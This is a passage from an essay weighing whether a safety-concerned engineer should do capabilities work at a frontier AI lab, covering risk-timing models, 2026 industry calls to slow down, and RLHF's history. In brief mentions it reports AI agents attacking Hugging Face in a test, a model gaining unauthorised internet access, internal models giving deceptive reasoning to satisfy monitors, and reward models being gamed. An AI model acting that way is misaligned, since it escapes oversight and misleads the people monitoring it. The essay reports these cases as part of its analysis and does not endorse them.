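Delaying AGI by a year is worthwhile if the reduction in the risk of everyone dying outweighs the harm the delay does. A decade-long lag between AGI's arrival and cures reaching patients would change little, because delaying AGI by a year would still delay the cures by a year.

The answer changes a lot with what AGI achieves and whose lives count:

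| Assumption | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AGI prevents nearly all deaths | 0.75 |
| AGI prevents half of deaths | 0.38 |
| AGI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.075 |
| AGI prevents nearly all deaths for a time, giving each person saved 10 more years, while extinction costs each person 40 years | 0.19 |
| AGI prevents nearly all deaths, and 800 billion present and future people count equally | 0.0075 |
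| The same, but AGI would also end a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | about 0.11 |

Counting future people lowers the break-even point sharply, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a year's delay would barely affect them. It doesn't fall to zero, though. If nuclear war or an engineered disease could also end humanity, and AGI would protect against them, waiting exposes future generations to those dangers for longer. The 0.1% in the table is only an illustration.

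The break-even point also falls slightly when AGI is very dangerous. Suppose AGI would still have a 20% chance of killing everyone after the delay. The people who died during the delay would have had only an 80% chance of being saved, so the break-even point falls from 0.75 to 0.6 percentage points.

The case for delay also depends on how much risk a year of preparation would remove. If it would remove a tenth of the risk, delay benefits people now alive when the starting risk is above about 7%. If it would remove only a twentieth, the threshold rises to about 13%. Ruth puts the chance that AGI kills everyone at 10%, so she should want a delay on the first assumption and oppose it on the second. No one can measure the effect of preparation precisely enough to tell which assumption is right.

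If AGI would prevent nearly all deaths, each hour of earlier arrival saves about 7,000 people. If a year of preparation would cut the risk of extinction by two percentage points, each hour of preparation lost leads to about 18,000 deaths on average. An engineer who brings AGI forward by a few hours could therefore do a great deal of good or harm, and which one depends on numbers that people are mostly guessing.

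### Bostrom's case for hurrying and then waiting

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, does a more elaborate version of this calculation. He considers only people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a risky operation, when refusing it is also dangerous.

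His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

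This is true for any *x* below about 97%. If success would instead give people 60 years, the limit falls to about 33%. The limits are this high because they compare having superintelligence with never having it. A lab employee affects when it arrives, and waiting for better odds can make sense even if going ahead today is better than never doing so.

Bostrom therefore asks how long to wait. He expects safety research to speed up once an AGI exists, because researchers can test the real system before anyone deploys it widely. In his model, safety progress is very fast for weeks or months, stays fast for perhaps a year, and then slows. Under many starting assumptions, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

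If Bostrom is right, capabilities work can help even when AGI is quite dangerous, but only if developers pause once they have it. Ruth would be speeding up the arrival of AGI without being able to guarantee the pause. The lab's managers will have a strong reason to cut a pause short if their closest rival is three months behind. Bostrom thinks the length of the pause may be easier to change than the date of AGI, and that small changes to the pause probably matter more.

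His timing model also overstates the harm of short delays. It spreads deaths evenly over time, so a life expectancy of 40 years means 2.5% of people die each year. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day implies less than 0.8%, because most people alive are fairly young and will die later. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, even a one-year wait does slightly more harm than good at the 2.5% rate, but at the actual death rate, continuing to wait is worthwhile for several years.

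A medical breakthrough that didn't need AGI would also change the result. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for AGI might make sense, since most people alive could expect to live to see it.

People's interests also conflict. A healthy person in their early twenties has well under a 0.1% chance of dying in a given year, while someone who is seriously ill might have a 20% chance. The sick person could reasonably accept a far more dangerous AGI to get it a year earlier. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more. This is worrying if the people who decide when to launch think mostly of themselves.

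In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the acceleration he finds in Bostrom's argument "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The deepest disagreement is about whether to count future generations. Bostrom showed in a 2003 paper that, if they count, even very long delays could be best, provided the delays reduce the risk of extinction. In his introduction to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that the paper leaves out important factors needed to find the best timing all things considered. A reader who cares about future people shouldn't treat the 97% figure as a reason to join a lab.

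### How the industry's position changed in 2026

Until September 2026, the heads of the leading labs mostly defended building AGI quickly but carefully. On 12 September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. He wrote that AI had begun to help build its successors, and that AI agents at OpenAI had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. He thought an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if the companies used it well. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the labs, coordinating the pace among companies in democratic countries, and eventually seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

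Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to take in evaluators too. Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, said that the essay pointed to the "right path forward". He had proposed in July that an industry body test models before release, and perhaps coordinate a slowdown if the risks became severe. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but that research was unlikely to slow and companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Musk's approach would do little to delay AGI, because a lab can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

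Governments were less willing. President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. By the end of November there were still no new laws or real enforcement, Axios reports in *AI leaders beg* (2026).

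In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called on Congress to require risk assessments and outside audits. He also suggested that labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The same day, OpenAI's leaders argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture, meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't.

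These people's change of mind is modest evidence that *v* is negative, at least at the current pace. They know more than outsiders about their unreleased systems, and calling those systems hard to control could drive customers away. But their statements don't prove that AGI is coming too fast, because they are still building it and rules could protect their companies from new competitors.

Amodei still opposes a full stop. He calls it "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states might build AI first, the benefits are great, and developers can build it safely. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek a deal with China, resuming slowly only if the talks failed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei allows. He also wants Amodei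 to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined it, which would show whether Amodei mainly objects to a unilateral pause or to any pause.

### Does a pause by one lab show that the others could slow down?

Employees who defend capabilities work often say that nobody can slow down, because any lab that tries will lose to its rivals. Interruptions to training in 2026 provide some evidence about this claim. OpenAI stopped training GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, for a little over two weeks in the summer, as The Indian Express reports in *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. In September it again halted training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October after strengthening its defences, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security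 overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic then postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. The company wanted better protection for its model weights and more work on alignment, and it reassigned more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. This is better evidence than OpenAI's halts that a lab can choose to slow down, because Anthropic wasn't responding to an emergency.

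Anthropic's decision shows that a company can accept some delay. It voluntarily gave up six weeks, a substantial part of a lead that may last only a few months. But this doesn't show that a lab could stop for a year. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition and the prospect of enormous stock-market flotations discourage them from doing so. OpenAI put off its flotation beyond 2026 while it continued its safety work, which suggests that this pressure is strong but can be resisted.

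A delay at one lab doesn't necessarily delay AGI by the same amount. Rivals keep working, and Anthropic's remaining researchers can improve their methods while they wait for the next training run. If the company's supply of chips grew fourfold a year, a six-week delay would let it start that run with about 17% more computing power. That would recover some of the lost time, but it would be much smaller than the sudden jump people fear after a long pause. The leading companies would probably have to slow together to delay the whole field by a year, and nobody has yet shown that they will.

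Rules that limit how fast labs can advance would also change the effect of Ruth's work. If the law required a 90-day wait between models, a faster training step would shorten each run but not the wait. If regulators limited the total rate of progress, and labs were already at the limit, her improvements would make training cheaper without bringing AGI forward.

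## What else does a person in a capabilities role affect?

Ruth would affect more than when AGI arrives. Two people who agree about timing can still disagree about whether she should take the job because they weigh its other effects differently.

### A firm no and a qualified yes

Several software engineers have asked Joe Rogero whether they should work at a frontier lab, and he always says no. In an essay defending that answer, he argues that the labs mainly produce research that hastens superhuman machines, and that none of them is on track to keep such machines compatible with human life. He advises against safety roles too, because he thinks most safety work at the labs enables or excuses further scaling without solving the hard problems. He would rather people work in policy or at independent groups such as METR.

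Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, reached a different conclusion in November 2025, when he left a large grant-making foundation for a job at Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he sounds nearly as worried as Rogero. He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks no company has an adequate plan for superintelligence. But he thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world on balance. A leading lab can study alarming behaviour in the newest models and publish what it finds, set standards that others copy, and support regulation with unusual credibility. He expects Anthropic to do more of this than its rivals, and he thinks that outweighs the harm of what it adds to the race. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he warns that the comparison must also include what Anthropic's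 staff would be doing instead.

Carlsmith separates the value of a company from the value of one job there. He writes that, to a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever the employer is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful company should expect to do harm. But a person whose work pushes in a better direction can be an exception. He knows safety-minded people at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he thinks many of them are right to be there.

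Carlsmith's own job is to help design Claude's character, and only part of his argument carries over to pretraining. Ruth would do good by strengthening Anthropic if it is good on balance, but if it is harmful, the exception doesn't help her, because the company is already pursuing faster training. She therefore needs to be much more confident in her employer than Carlsmith needs to be, and he admits he is less sure of Anthropic than he would like.

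### Which lab leads

A faster training step helps Ruth's lab before it helps anyone else, so it may change who builds AGI first. Suppose two labs are so close that either could win by up to 90 days, with every gap in that range equally likely. Giving one of them an extra day then has a 1 in 180 chance of changing the winner. If the risk of everyone dying would be two percentage points lower with the more careful lab in front, giving that lab a day cuts the risk by 2/180, or about 0.011 points. If a year of preparation would also cut the risk by two points, losing a day of it adds about 0.0055 points. On these invented numbers, Ruth's effect on who leads matters more than her effect on the date.

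The result depends on how different the labs are. If they would behave the same way with a lead, it doesn't matter which one has it, and if Ruth joins the less careful lab, both effects are bad. Expert 9 in the 80,000 Hours survey calls it extremely irresponsible to speed up "friendly" developers on the grounds that they should get there first. Expert 3 says a well-meaning team also has to notice when its system isn't safe, which is much harder than trying to make it safe. Carlsmith distrusts any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing when that would cripple its business. Anthropic's six-week delay this winter is some evidence that it would use a lead well, but the delay came nowhere near crippling its business.

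Expert 9 also warns against judging a lab by its reputation alone. Some companies with a poor reputation among safety researchers have teams that care a great deal about alignment, and some that constantly talk about safety have large teams accelerating capabilities. Ruth would join a team that accelerates capabilities wherever she did pretraining.

### What rivals copy

A lab's success can also draw in money and competitors. Expert 5 objects to publishing capability advances, releasing models openly, and doing anything that makes starting an AI company look profitable. Expert 5 sums up this position as "Closed is cooperating. Open is defecting," and advises anyone who must work in AI to find an employer that doesn't push the frontier, get a clear statement that its research will stay private, and avoid colleagues who will be sad about not publishing exciting papers.

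Expert 3 accepts that a private team that understands the dangers can do capabilities research responsibly, but doubts most claims of secrecy. Labs tend to publish enough for an attentive reader to work out their methods, often because they think they couldn't hire the best people otherwise, and they stop publishing only when it is too late. Expert 6 agrees that keeping work private can remove much or all of its harm, but secrecy can fail, and it keeps useful results from safety researchers elsewhere.

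Fixes to a computing cluster don't impress investors, so Ruth would attract little new money to the field. Her methods could still reach rivals when colleagues change jobs, and the sooner rivals get them, the less she adds to her lab's lead. So a candidate who justifies a job by saying it keeps a careful lab ahead is relying on that lab to keep its secrets.

### Skills and money

Many people take a capabilities job to learn skills they can later use for safety. Expert 1 thinks this is worthwhile for junior technical staff, even if capabilities work is fairly harmful, because they learn a lot while contributing little. Expert 8 expects important safety ideas to come from fields that now look like capabilities work. Interpretability, the study of how models work internally, was on the edge of safety research a few years ago, and many people now see it as a valuable long-term bet.

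Rogero once accepted the argument from experience. He changed his mind when a coworker pointed out that the labs' hiring bar is so high that anyone who clears it can probably already do good research elsewhere. He also describes the labs as poor places to learn, with chaotic hierarchies, high turnover and little mentoring. His objection is strong in Ruth's case, since the evaluator has already offered her a job, but weaker for a graduate with no such offer.

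Ruth would still learn how a frontier training run works, which few evaluators have seen from inside. But if AGI is four years away and she spends two years at the lab, she would have only two years left to use what she learned. Expert 6 would tell her not to take the role for the experience. This respondent advises against work on the bottlenecks to AGI, even when it would help someone's career, unless it has a clear safety benefit or careful safeguards.

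Money is easier to count. The midpoints of the two pay ranges in the adverts differ by about $205,000 a year before tax, enough to pay about half of a mid-range METR salary. Shares could be worth far more. According to an Anthropic employee, the company matches share donations three to one for early staff, on up to half of their shares, and one to one for later staff, on up to a quarter. A later hire with $1 million in shares could therefore turn a gift of $250,000 into $500,000.

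The gift does the most good if the recipient is short of money. If the evaluator is short of engineers who understand very large clusters, half a salary won't replace Ruth. Employees may also have to wait for a chance to sell their shares, and the money may matter less by then. Shares also give their owner a reason to want the company to succeed, a bias that Carlsmith acknowledges in his own case.

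### What joining tells other people

When someone worried about AI joins a lab, others may take it as a sign that the lab is trustworthy. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Ellen calls the result safety-washing and says that looking serious about safety helps a company recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and reassure customers. Ellen also criticised 80,000 Hours for advertising lab jobs. One of its staff replied that such jobs, even outside safety, could be the best next step for some readers.

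The argument applies less to Ruth than to a well-known safety researcher, because no lab will reassure Congress by pointing to an engineer on its pretraining team. But her friends know she worries about AGI, and one or two might apply because she did. Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by publishing a long account of his disagreements with his new employer, and Ruth could tell her friends where she disagrees with hers.

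Refusing the offer would convey even less, because almost nobody would hear of it. Ellen replies that this shouldn't be treated only as an individual decision. If a whole community stopped recommending lab jobs and said why, outsiders would notice. Expert 3 likewise says that each new recruit undermines, among other things, the cultural effect of conscientious people refusing together.

### The chance to report wrongdoing

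An employee may learn something the public needs to know. A commenter under Ellen's post suggests that capabilities staff are better placed to learn such things than safety staff, who may not see everything the lab is developing. Ruth would know if managers started a training run before finishing a safeguard they had promised.

Rogero gives three reasons not to expect much from whistleblowing. Labs will restrict the most sensitive information to senior staff, increasingly so as the stakes rise. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, because the company can move them away from important work even if the law prevents it from firing them. There may also be no single moment of obvious danger, and something that alarms an engineer may look like a routine technical problem to a senator.

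Contracts can make speaking out even harder. In 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. Wiblin thinks the reasons they say they were given are weak, and cites a Wall Street Journal report that traces the firings to a leak investigation. OpenAI has referred to a serious breach of trust without saying exactly what it was. Whatever happened, the firings give other employees a reason to be nervous about talking.

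Lab employees do still talk to reporters. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources. According to Daily Sabah's summary of her report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, some insiders want training to stop, and the most advanced internal models reportedly give deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. No one person had to risk everything for the public to learn this, but an additional source adds less when two dozen people are already talking.

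Suppose there is a 5% chance that the lab hides something serious while Ruth is there, a 10% chance that she sees it and would be the only one to report it, and a 20% chance that her report changes the outcome. Multiplying these rough estimates gives her a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing the outcome by reporting. This is small, but it could still matter if she prevented a catastrophe.

### Influence on colleagues and company policy

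Expert 8 thinks much of safety researchers' value comes from their influence on the organisations they work in, and would like worried people throughout those organisations. The commenter under Ellen's post argues that an engineer who builds the models and is frightened of them is harder to ignore than a safety researcher, whose warnings colleagues can dismiss as part of the job.

Expert 10 advises such an engineer to spend at least 95% of the time doing the job well and the rest asking about the company's decisions and objecting to bad ones. Criticism carries more weight from a strong performer. This is a drawback in a capabilities role, because Ruth would earn the right to be heard by making training faster. Expert 4 thinks influence also takes seniority, and favours taking a capabilities job to lobby for safety only if the post is very senior.

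Rogero doubts that even this would work. Someone who wanted to steer a lab would have to reach an influential position without absorbing the company's outlook, push against its commercial incentives, and then survive the backlash long enough to matter. He thinks people have already tried this at OpenAI and failed, since many of its safety-minded staff left. In his view, no new employee will be able to slow the development of superhuman AI from inside.

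There is better evidence for smaller victories. Wiblin considers the record of public and staff pressure on the labs "pretty remarkable" given the effort involved. He thinks the pressure works partly because the companies fear losing talented people. One of his examples is a federal bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated privately. Under it, the federal government could halt a model's training only if the Commerce Secretary personally approved a detailed case and won it in a single court in Washington, and each order would lapse after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden most of the main state laws on AI. After fierce criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state laws. When Wiblin wrote, the company was offering to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not to let them halt training.

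So pressure changed something, but not the part Wiblin cared about most. He doesn't separate the effect of Anthropic's staff from that of its outside critics, and Ruth could be an outside critic from Berkeley.

### The July 2026 letter

The largest show of concern by lab employees came on 28 July 2026, with the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all working at companies that build frontier models. They warned that AI could soon automate AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They also wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

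The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They didn't specify any tools, but these might include ways for governments to check that rivals are keeping an agreement. They also didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. This allowed people with very different views to sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must slow the race to survive, while a colleague who signs as viemccoy opposes stopping and looks forward to many superintelligences living alongside people.

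OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely and securely.

At first sight this is impressive evidence of staff influence, since two rival companies publicly agreed with what their employees wanted. But three facts weaken it:

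- Leaders were among the signatories. They included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the letter can't show that junior staff changed their bosses' minds.
- The companies had already taken similar positions. Anthropic said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI. About a week later, Altman and Pachocki proposed an international body that could slow development when necessary, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports.
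- OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face only a week before. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and he was soon saying that the world might have to pace AI development.

The signatories were also a small minority of staff. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz reproduces a count from the evening of the launch, based on LinkedIn employee numbers. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Mowshowitz nevertheless calls the letter the most important open letter in years, and thinks a much larger share of the field's biggest names signed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, welcomed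 the letter as progress but thought it badly understated the danger.

One of Mowshowitz's readers doubts that a staff letter will influence the government. This reader argues that such letters work when they threaten management, as when OpenAI's employees demanded Altman's return in 2023. Another reader, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replies that public signals like these letters are very useful because they give officials political cover to act. Congress had passed no new law by the end of November, which so far supports the first reader's view.

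The letter probably made it easier for employees to see that people at rival labs shared their fears. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, gave this as a reason for signing. Google and OpenAI staff had used the same reasoning in an earlier letter about military AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* recounts that they wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies, and that this could work only if employees didn't know where their counterparts stood.

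Adding Ruth's signature to 1,133 others would almost certainly not have changed how the companies responded. The organisers and the first few senior signatories may have made a difference, because others might not have signed without them, but a new pretraining engineer would have been neither. She would have needed a job at a frontier company to sign, but a security or safety role would have been enough, so the letter is a better argument for working at a lab than for doing capabilities work there.

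### Trust between the labs

Expert 11, who sees good faith between the first few labs as the main thing people can affect, proposes a way to measure one person's contribution to it. Suppose Lab A is estimating the chance that Lab B would turn against it if B were the first to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world profoundly. An employee who honestly causes A to lower that estimate by 1% makes a "1% good-faith-contribution".

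In Expert 11's view, a 1% contribution is enough to justify capabilities work at a top-five lab, 10% is more than enough, and 0.1% might be too small. Expert 11 doesn't say whether these are percentage points or fractions of the existing estimate. If the estimate for Lab A is 40%, a 1% contribution could lower it to 39% or only to 39.6%.

Expert 11 doesn't explain where the thresholds come from, and nobody can measure a lab's suspicions this precisely, but the thresholds show how demanding the condition is. If *Pacing the Frontier* made the major labs 10% less suspicious of one another, which is a generous assumption, and all 1,134 launch-day signatories deserve equal credit, then each contributed less than 0.01%. That is under a tenth of the amount that Expert 11 considers doubtful. A chief scientist who negotiates with rivals could plausibly reduce suspicion by 1%, but an engineer who spends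 her days tracing broken hardware almost certainly couldn't.

Expert 11 thinks people who can't tell whether they are improving relations between the labs should probably not do capabilities research in any setting, which would rule out most applicants. Expert 11 also thinks work on basic capabilities at a small company is probably fine if it doesn't push the state of the art or undercut large labs that are trying to stop harmful technology from spreading.

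### Questions about a particular project

Expert 6 asks six questions about what a project does, and puts little weight on whether someone can label it "capabilities" at a glance. The table applies these questions to two projects that Ruth's lab might give her. One is making a training step faster, and the other is training a model to help people find mistakes in other models' work.

| Question | Faster training step | Model that finds other models' mistakes |
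|---|---|---|
| Does it remove a bottleneck to AGI? | yes, unless it suits only one generation of chips | only slightly |
| Does it lead others to invest more or work on safety? | hardly, if it stays private | possibly both |
| Does it reduce the room for a sudden jump in spending near AGI? | no | no |
| Does it raise the risk of losing control, or just make models more useful? | may raise it, through a more capable base model | mostly makes them more useful |
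| Does it make new safety research possible? | only by supplying a better model to study | yes |
| How will the lab use and disclose it? | privately, in its next model | perhaps openly, so others can use it |

Counting the answers isn't enough, because one serious harm could outweigh five small benefits. Still, Ruth's faster training step is close to what Expert 6 advises people to avoid, because it removes a bottleneck and has no clear safety benefit. The main thing in its favour is that it would mostly stay inside the lab. Expert 6 considers publicly disclosed work on bottlenecks probably harmful, "but not obviously so".

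Expert 6 recommends discussing a safety project with other people before starting it if it might also speed up AGI, and expects that most such projects should go ahead. A single project that isn't meant to advance capabilities will probably advance them very little compared with the many projects that are. Before accepting, Ruth could ask her prospective manager the six questions, and how much of her first year she would spend on each kind of work.

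## How did earlier predictions about such work turn out?

Ruth's answers to those questions would be predictions, and other people have had to make similar ones. Three cases come from AI: the founding of OpenAI, a training technique that safety researchers developed, and the founding of Anthropic. The fourth is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, and we know far more about how it turned out.

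### OpenAI as a counterweight

When OpenAI launched as a non-profit lab in December 2015, it promised to advance AI in whatever way would most benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" (OpenAI, 2015). Its founders wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI would come within reach. They thought that when it did, the world would need a leading lab that put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interest. They planned to share any patents and to encourage researchers to publish. Backers including Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amazon's cloud business committed $1 billion, of which the lab expected to spend only a tiny fraction in its first few years.

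Some reporters saw the new lab, OpenAI, as a way to stop anyone from monopolising AI. The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company* (2015) described the aim as preventing "an AI superpower takeover". Higginbotham (2015) reported in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center* that OpenAI would make any advances public. The founders were slightly more cautious. They wrote in their press release, which Conn (2015) reproduced that day in *OpenAI Announced*, that they wanted AI spread as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". The copy now on OpenAI's website lacks the word "safely".

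OpenAI's plan partly worked, in that no single company controls the frontier today, but its financial independence didn't last. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and by 2026 OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. It also stopped publishing the design of its strongest models. Yoshua Bengio, who was one of OpenAI's advisers at its launch, now asks employees to leave frontier labs.

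The founders' two aims conflicted. A lab can be a counterweight to its rivals only if its models are about as good as theirs, and training such models came to cost far more than donors were likely to give. Investors could cover the cost, but they wanted a return.

What would have happened without OpenAI depends largely on what Google would have done. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and OpenAI's Alec Radford then introduced the idea of pretraining it to generate text. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who worked at OpenAI until 2021, mentions that Google originally decided not to scale up language models aggressively. If Google had stuck to that decision and nobody else had scaled them up, OpenAI may have brought AGI forward by years. But OpenAI's founders would have worked somewhere, and Christiano thinks pretraining a transformer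 on text was a natural thing to try.

Even if founding OpenAI greatly accelerated AI development, it wouldn't necessarily have been a mistake. Someone who thinks a Google monopoly would have been dangerous could accept some lost time to avoid it.

### How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is a better test of what one researcher can foresee. In the form that OpenAI used for its chatbots, it has four steps:

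1. People write good answers to a range of requests, and engineers train a base model to imitate them.
2. The model produces several answers to each new request, and people mark which they prefer.
3. Engineers train a second model, called the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts people's choices.
4. The first model goes through reinforcement learning on many more requests, with the reward model supplying the scores.

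The reward model turns comparisons into scores with a simple formula. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, then

chance that a person prefers A = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b*))

Equal scores give a 50% chance. A one-point lead for A raises the chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions match people's choices as closely as possible.

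Engineers need a reward model because the fourth step uses far more judgements than people could supply. But the reward model only imitates human judgement, and the first model may learn to write answers that the reward model overrates. Engineers therefore usually penalise the first model for moving too far from how it behaved before the fourth step. People can also prefer an answer that merely looks right, and this penalty doesn't fix that.

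### What its developers expected

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023) explains why Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) from 2017 to 2020. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge a model's actions and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He knew this might fail for very capable systems, whose actions people can't easily evaluate. But most researchers he talked to thought even the basic version was impractical, so few were interested in fixing its deeper problems. He wanted to get it working so that researchers could start on those problems.

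The basic version worked. Christiano's manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use feedback from real people immediately, and their first project was surprisingly successful. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team that applied the method to language models and finished its first project in 2019. Other OpenAI staff later adapted the method for products.

Christiano's forecasts were less accurate on timing. He had hoped to finish the language-model version in the first half of 2018 and to have a prototype of a more ambitious method by the end of that year, and he says both estimates were about 2.5 times too optimistic. He also expected more advanced methods, such as having AI systems debate each other, to show interesting results on models roughly 100 times smaller than they needed. He calls this the big miscalculation, because researchers could have worked on something else while waiting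 for better models.

This is mostly Christiano's recollection from 2023, after ChatGPT had made RLHF famous, so OpenAI's launch announcement is stronger evidence of what people expected. A critic in the comments remembers Christiano and others arguing earlier that RLHF was unlikely to matter much commercially, because companies would already be working on it if it did. The critic admits this memory may be inaccurate.

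### Did it speed up AI?

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January, making it the fastest-growing consumer app up to then, according to a Reuters story quoted in the comments on Christiano's post.

Christiano's "wild guess" is that his work on RLHF and early language models made him one of the 100 people who most accelerated AI in those years, but not one of the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

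The critic thought that ChatGPT alone was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano at first found the figure unreasonable. When it became clear that the critic was comparing it with total AI investment of $200 billion to $500 billion a year, Christiano said he could probably accept an estimate of a 2 to 5% increase.

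They still disagreed about how much the investment sped up AGI. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release brought AGI one to four weeks closer. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because investment inspired by ChatGPT would target AGI more directly than most AI spending, and so might do three to five times as much to speed it up. The critic also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

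Christiano's estimate of a few days is for his own work, while the longer estimates are for an entire product, so they are easy to misread. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF, which would make RLHF responsible for at least 4 to 8 weeks, but Christiano was one of several people who developed it.

Christiano also objected that if every important event in AI got credit for $10 billion, the total would be far more than anyone had invested. He later conceded that this reasoning was partly wrong. Suppose 100 independent events each raise or lower investment by $10 billion, with equal probability. Many of them cancel out, so the typical swing is

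√100 × $10 billion = $100 billion

It isn't $1,000 billion. Many events can therefore each have a large effect without implying impossible totals.

### Would ChatGPT have succeeded without it?

Christiano thinks OpenAI could have trained a chatbot similar to ChatGPT by having it imitate good conversations. In his view, ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and because people hadn't realised how good language models had become. They would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

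OpenAI had released a model that learned by imitating highly rated answers, then a later version that used RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. Another commenter found ChatGPT much better at conversation than the earlier model. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions, including the training data, so these rough comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF.

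The other comparison was Microsoft's chatbot for its Bing search engine, nicknamed Sydney, which became notorious for its aggressive behaviour in February 2023. The critic relied on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and took its failure as evidence that the technique was commercially essential. Another commenter blamed bad training instead, pointing out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF didn't. A third suggested that RLHF does little to improve a chatbot's good answers but more to prevent bad ones, which could still decide whether a company is willing to release it.

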